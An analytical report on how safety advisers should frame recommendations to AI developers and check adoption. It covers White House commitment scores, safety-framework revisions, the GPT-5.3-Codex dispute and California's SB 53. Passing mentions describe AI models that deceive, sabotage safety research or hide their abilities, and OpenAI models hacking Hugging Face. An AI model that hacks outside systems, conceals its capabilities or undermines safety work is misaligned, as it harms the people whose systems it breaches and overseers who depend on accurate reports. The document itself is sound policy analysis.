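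The condition also has to be one that somebody can check. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that all of them are careful, so a single secretive rival is enough to prevent it from applying. A better condition would name fewer companies and a clearer test:

> If an outside auditor confirms that the company's two closest rivals wait 30 days before using a new model for AI research, the company will do the same, starting with its next model.

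Each company could publish such a policy separately. That probably carries less legal risk than a private deal, though the September lawsuit shows that public statements can also lead to legal trouble.

The last option is to publish two lists together, as Anthropic did, one of measures the company should take now and one of measures that would be enough. Each list should go to whoever can act on it. A company can restrict access to its own weights, but only governments can negotiate with China or offer the help that RAND thought SL5 would need. The adviser should also state how much risk would remain if the company did everything on the first list. Otherwise people will quote that list as if it were the whole recommendation.

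### Modest or ambitious requests

People who favour modest requests think advisers spend too much time on demanding measures that companies will never adopt. Safety staff at a company may have a small budget, a few colleagues and no power to stop a release. They can't act on a plan that works only if the whole company stops, but they could have a cheap monitor or a better test running next month. The best advice is whatever reduces risk most for the usefulness the company is willing to give up. Some of the danger may also come before any government acts, and then modest measures will be the only ones available.

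The opposing argument is that a modest request understates the danger. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, urged people in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) to say what they believe about the risk, even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who seems embarrassed by the worry makes it easier to dismiss. A request gives a similar cue. If an adviser says that AI could kill everyone and then asks for a two-week wait, a sensible executive may conclude that the adviser doesn't believe it.

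Several critics made this kind of objection to Anthropic's measures. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver should stop, and that a 14-day wait was like slowing to 85. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted the value of a race to match Anthropic's practices because he considered even those woefully inadequate. Mowshowitz (2026) also reported, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

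Much of this disagreement is about the size of the danger rather than tactics. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. If Lifland is right, no set of measures at one company can be enough, and an adviser who talks only to companies won't reach the governments that would negotiate such an agreement.

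Modest requests may also make larger ones harder to win later. Once a 14-day wait is normal, a company can describe 60 days as extreme. Events in 2026 also give some reason not to tailor advice too closely to the politics of the moment. In February Anthropic cited an anti-regulatory climate as a reason to promise less, but by September the heads of its main rivals were publicly agreeing to slow down. An adviser who had assumed February's climate was permanent would have asked for too little in the autumn. However, nobody knows how much ambitious requests contributed to the change, and faster progress and alarming behaviour by AI models may have contributed more.

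Soares's argument is mainly about honesty, and an adviser can be honest about the danger while asking for something small. For example, the adviser could say, "This would remove about a tenth of the risk, and here is what would remove most of it." People still disagree about whether adding the larger request makes developers more or less likely to accept the smaller one.

The choice between recommending a full measure and a modest one can depend on whether a public request influences governments. In an invented example, the full measure would remove 80% of a risk and the modest one 10%, and a company has a 5% chance of adopting the full measure and a 60% chance of adopting the modest one. Asking for the modest measure then removes 6% of the risk on average (60% of 10%), compared with 4% for the full one (5% of 80%). But if publicly asking for the full measure adds three percentage points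 to the chance that it happens, because governments take up the idea, that request removes 6.4% on average (8% of 80%), slightly more than the modest one.

Publishing both measures does better still, even if the company never considers more than the modest one. The three-point chance of government action removes 2.4% on average, and the modest measure adds about 5.8% in the cases where governments don't act, for a total of about 8.2%. The longer list could annoy the company and make it less willing to adopt the modest measure. In this example, the chance that the company adopts it would have to fall from 60% to below about 37% before the adviser did better by leaving out the full measure.

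Nobody has measured either effect, so advisers have to guess. The company's safety staff are probably the best people to ask, since they will know whether a public demand for the full measure would strengthen their position with executives or make the modest one harder to get approved.

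## Checking whether a recommendation was adopted, and what law adds

A company may approve a recommendation and never carry it out, so somebody has to check. Each of the four levels of adoption needs its own evidence, because a company can endorse a measure without writing it into policy, or carry it out regularly without having endorsed it.

### Checking each level

Suppose a frontier developer has agreed to the hacking test described earlier, in which each new model attacks 30 simulated company networks before anyone outside the training team can use it. An adviser could ask for this evidence:

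| Level | Evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | A signed statement that names the test | It may be vague, or cover only models the company doesn't make |
| Written into policy | Dated copies of the current policy and the one before it | The company may allow exceptions or change the text later |
| Done routinely | Test records for releases that the adviser picks at random | The company may show only the releases it tested |
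| Done well enough to reduce risk | The result on a model whose abilities are already known, and a list of what engineers fixed | One good result may be luck, and so may a year without accidents |

An adviser should first check which models a company's endorsement covers. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about models more powerful than the industry's current best. A company slightly behind the leader could therefore release a new best model of its own that the commitments didn't cover. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that when more companies signed that September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

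A written policy should name anyone who can waive the test, and the adviser should save a copy. Zhu (*Silent Revision*, 2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks that could still be found, and found nine files that companies had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label. Two of the replacements materially changed a commitment.

To check routine use, the adviser should start from the engineers' list of everything the company released, because the safety team's list of tests omits untested releases. If the company skips the test for one release in ten, a random sample of ten releases has a 65% chance of including a skipped one (1 − 0.9^10), and a sample of 29 has a 95% chance. The adviser should also compare when each test was run with when other staff first used the model, since a test run a week after that first use doesn't follow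 the recommendation.

Quality is the hardest level to check. One method is to give the evaluation team an older model that outside testers have already seen break into five of the networks, without telling the team the result. If the team reports only one break-in, its test is too weak. Another method is to ask what the company changed because of its last ten tests. If it changed nothing, its models may be harmless, the tests may be weak, or the company may be ignoring the results. Incident counts are a poor substitute for these checks, because a company that starts looking properly will find more incidents.

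Checking whether a company adopted a recommendation requires comparing what it does now with what it did before. If it was already running the recommended test, the adviser's recommendation achieved nothing, even if the records show the test being run.

Outsiders can rarely get the records needed for the last two levels, so they should report "we found no evidence" separately from "the company doesn't do it". This distinction matters a great deal for the best study of whether AI companies keep their promises.

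### How companies scored on their White House commitments

Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, the last of them Apple in July 2024. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Many of the disagreements were caused by vague wording, such as the promise to work on "protecting children", which didn't say how.

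The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, and Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37%. Apple came last with 13%. The study gives two figures each for Palantir (37% and 47%) and Scale AI (37% and 40%).

Scores varied even more by type of measure:

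| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

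The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically. The eight that do make them averaged about 84%, still the highest score. The bottom score would be 23% if Palantir received credit for all three security indicators, as it does in the study's detailed table but not in its text.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. But only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it protects its weights. A less common practice can therefore score higher than a more common one. Suppose ten of the 16 companies have a programme for detecting insider threats but only one mentions it publicly, while five companies publicly report their models' limitations. The insider-threat indicator would score 6%, and the limitations indicator would score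 31%.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. An adviser can therefore learn from the scores which companies have shown the public that they did something, but very little about whether they did it well.

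Companies could make it much easier to check whether they adopted a recommendation. Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it did about each. Wang and colleagues suggest that all signatories publish a similar report six months after making a commitment. An adviser can ask for one as part of the recommendation.

### Whether companies kept the cheaper promises

Some of the results look as if companies did whatever was easiest. All 16 got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a government consortium, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models, but only five reported safety evaluations. Only two had red-teamed for every kind of risk on the White House's list.

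Other results don't fit this pattern. Twelve companies got credit for advancing AI safety research, which can be expensive, but none got credit for helping citizens understand the technology, even though that can be done for little money. The low standard for credit may explain the first result, since a company could presumably qualify with a little research.

The study can't settle the question because it has no data on costs. The cheap measures also tend to be the visible ones. Reporting a model's abilities automatically leaves public evidence, while restricting access to its weights does not. Some measures also didn't suit every signatory. Several companies mostly don't develop models, so their scores of zero for protecting weights may have nothing to do with cost.

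The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may simply have more staff for safety work and for writing about it.

To test whether cost affects adoption, researchers would need cost estimates made before each company decided, access to its internal records afterwards, and a comparison of cheap and expensive measures within the same company. Nobody appears to have done this for AI developers. The White House scores are consistent with low cost helping adoption, but they would look much the same if companies had adopted everything and published only what was easy to publish.

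### Counting safety frameworks and comparing them

The number of companies with a published safety framework is the simplest measure of how many have reached the second level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, counted the same twelve in March and December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. Twenty companies have promised to publish a framework under the commitments that began at the Seoul summit, so about 60% have published one. IBM and Samsung have published similar documents that METR doesn't include in its count.

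More frameworks can include a recommended element even as their existing commitments get weaker. Between METR's two editions, the number of frameworks with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight, and the number with some form of accountability rose from ten to twelve. Zhu, who compared successive versions line by line, found that 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. METR's table counts a framework as having accountability once it adds a vague paragraph on the subject, even if ten specific promises elsewhere become weaker.

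Companies also don't explain most of the changes clearly. Where a company had published some account of a revision, readers couldn't fully identify 64% of the important changes from it. The account mentioned about half of these in general terms and left out the rest. Companies were more open about strengthening commitments than weakening them. Readers couldn't fully identify 52% of the strengthened commitments, compared with 70% of the weakened ones. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace. It later removed the number and the dates, and its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

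Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no second person checked Zhu's judgements independently. When other models recoded a sample, the figures changed by several points, but the direction of the results did not. The study covers only what companies wrote, so a weaker promise doesn't prove that a company's practice got worse. But an adviser who sees a recommendation in a company's framework should compare the old and new texts after every revision rather than rely on the company's summary.

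### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. Outsiders could read the company's framework and its safety report on the model, but they still disagreed about whether OpenAI had followed its own rules.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model that reaches "High" capability in a dangerous field to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. OpenAI said in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. This is a sensible precaution when tests are inconclusive, and Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did the same in 2025.

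According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automatic monitors that sent suspicious traffic to a less capable model. Fortune (2026) also listed restricted access to advanced capabilities and action against abusers. These safeguards mainly protect against people who misuse the model.

According to Fortune's report on the complaint (2026), the framework also requires safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop the AI itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

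OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". It said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to act on its own for long periods. It had explained this in the safety report released with the model. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the complainant's side, since its author, Gallagher, writes for the Midas Project. Gallagher adds that OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 of the safety report that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard, and that OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for long-range autonomy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the framework wasn't ambiguous.

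The critics have the stronger case on the wording. As Fortune describes it, high cybersecurity risk is enough to trigger the requirement, and OpenAI explained the extra condition about autonomy only when it released the model. OpenAI's doubts about whether the model was really High don't help its case much, because it said it was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI also has no good way to test whether the extra condition is met, which makes that condition a weak reason to leave out a safeguard.

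OpenAI's position may still be reasonable as policy. A model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm on its own initiative, so misuse could well be the bigger danger. But if that was its view, OpenAI should have changed the framework before the release. Outsiders also can't rule out that it had relevant safeguards it didn't describe.

A recommendation should therefore state its trigger so exactly that nobody can add a condition later, and name who decides when people disagree. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships. A similar dispute followed in July, after OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. Critics told Fortune (2026) that an internal model seemed to have reached the framework's highest level, "Critical", at which OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

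### How law changes the decision

The Midas Project's complaint carried more weight than it would have a year earlier because it alleged a breach of California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Laws like this can change what a company considers worth doing.

Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year and saves it $4 million a year in accidents and lost customers. Adopting it would lose the company $6 million a year, so the company refuses. If refusing can bring a $50 million fine, the safeguard is worth its cost if the company expects at least a 12% chance each year of being caught (12% of $50 million is $6 million). If the fine is $1 million, adopting the safeguard costs more than refusing, even if the regulator is certain to catch the company. Gallagher says the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation and thinks this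 does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Fines for repeated violations would add up, though, and a public finding that a company broke the law could hurt it far more than the fine.

Laws can also raise awareness, as the EU's data protection rules did among European practitioners. Voluntary rules can have the same effect, since in studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, the Australian government's AI ethics principles shaped practitioners' awareness there. Regulation has also influenced routine work. German practitioners described formal requirements for explaining what models do, which came partly from the law and partly from clients and company policies.

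Law also leads to disclosure, which gives outsiders something to check. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories to its safety chapter must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must also review their safety framework at least every twelve months, record how and why they changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

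When the relevant duties took effect in August 2025, the European Commission's list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most for catastrophic risks. Yet Zhu found no public account of any of the changes to xAI's framework, including 44 important ones between December 2025 and June 2026. xAI may have explained them privately to the AI Office. Outsiders can therefore learn from a signature what a company has agreed to show the regulator, which may be more than the public sees.

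### California's SB 53 after a year

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, a threshold that Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a way to spare smaller companies. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

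In November 2026, Carnegie researchers and others published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53. It called the law "a critical first step" and argued that the law lets companies design their own safety practices while giving the government power to verify what they say. This approach suits a field in which regulating too early could lock in bad policy and waiting too long could leave people unprotected. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws.

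But the researchers also found that California still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They said the state needs better ways to evaluate models, has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Their conclusions support the law's approach, but they don't establish that it has made any company safer.

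The Hugging Face hack was the most prominent AI incident in the first year of California's AI safety law, but the state said it didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Even when companies do report an incident, the public may learn little, because the reports are exempt from public records requests, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). State laws also don't say what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence a developer must keep, according to LaRoche (2026) in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

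Insiders could fill some of these gaps, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late changes to the bill narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Some employees who know a test was skipped may therefore be unable to report it safely.

The law also doesn't require outside audits. Another California law creates a class of government-approved auditors, but developers don't have to use them (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An audit can count in a company's favour if somebody later sues it, which gives companies some reason to get one. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, and broader incident reporting.

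### When compliance becomes box-ticking

A company can obey a law in a way that does little for safety. Deng and colleagues studied finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, and found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the support or experts to do it, so the testing remained improvised. Practitioners elsewhere worried that safety documentation would become a compliance exercise that nobody learned from.

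SB 53 can create a related problem. It requires companies to follow frameworks they write themselves, so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and says it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If so, an auditor could truthfully report that Anthropic had complied, while Anthropic remained free to drop its more detailed, voluntary promises, as it did with its promise to pause.

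The duty to justify changes hasn't obviously made companies more open either. Zhu found that readers couldn't fully identify 60% of important changes in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67% in the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to say that the law failed, but a company can satisfy the duty with a general explanation that leaves out most of the details. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. This would take little work, since a company could publish a marked-up copy, as Anthropic already does for most revisions of its scaling policy.

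Numerical limits allow a different kind of box-ticking. According to Gallagher, xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, which met the limit, but a model that lies 49% of the time is hardly safer than one that lies 51%. A checker should look at how far a result is from the limit, and ask who chose the limit and why.

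There is a reasonable case for letting companies write their own frameworks for now. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Gallagher agrees that legislators probably shouldn't write technical standards, but doesn't think companies should either. Gallagher's model is financial accounting. In the US, an expert nonprofit writes accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies don't write the rules for their own audits.

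Stricter standards needn't require new practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculates that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at a peer would score 54%, three times the current median. This is good evidence that each practice is realistic for at least one company, but weaker evidence that one company could adopt them all at once.

### Whether compulsion refutes the claim

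A practical measure is one whose cost the developer will accept, so a law can make a measure practical by making refusal more expensive. In the example above, the safeguard still costs $10 million, but the company now prefers paying for it to risking a $50 million fine. The claim that developers adopt only what is practical is therefore consistent with a law forcing a company to adopt a measure it had rejected as too expensive.

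It does refute the advice, often drawn from the claim, to recommend only what developers would accept today. An adviser who followed that advice would never propose the measures for which a law is most useful, such as those that mainly protect people outside the company, or those a company rejects only because its rivals wouldn't do the same. A law that covers all the rivals addresses that objection directly, but a law can't make a measure realistic if nobody knows how to carry it out.

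Much of the argument about practicality then shifts to lawmaking. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, test them for safety and pay for an outside audit every year. It passed both chambers in 2024, but the governor vetoed it and asked a group of experts for "workable guardrails". Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 replaced most of the earlier bill's demands with disclosure requirements. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that even this version became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

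Legislators can apply a broader test than a company would, weighing harm to the public as well as the cost to the developer. But they depend on the industry for much of their information about cost, and companies have their own interests in what they tell legislators. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, it said the law should go further. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. A company's view of what is practical can evidently change within a year for reasons that have little to do with the measure's cost.

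After a law passes, the developer still decides how many people to assign to a measure, how hard they look for problems and how to interpret unclear sentences in its own framework. A law can force a developer to write a measure down and, with inspections, to carry it out routinely. How well the developer does this still depends on the people doing the work, so an adviser who has won a legal requirement should go back to the engineers and ask what would make the measure easier to do properly.
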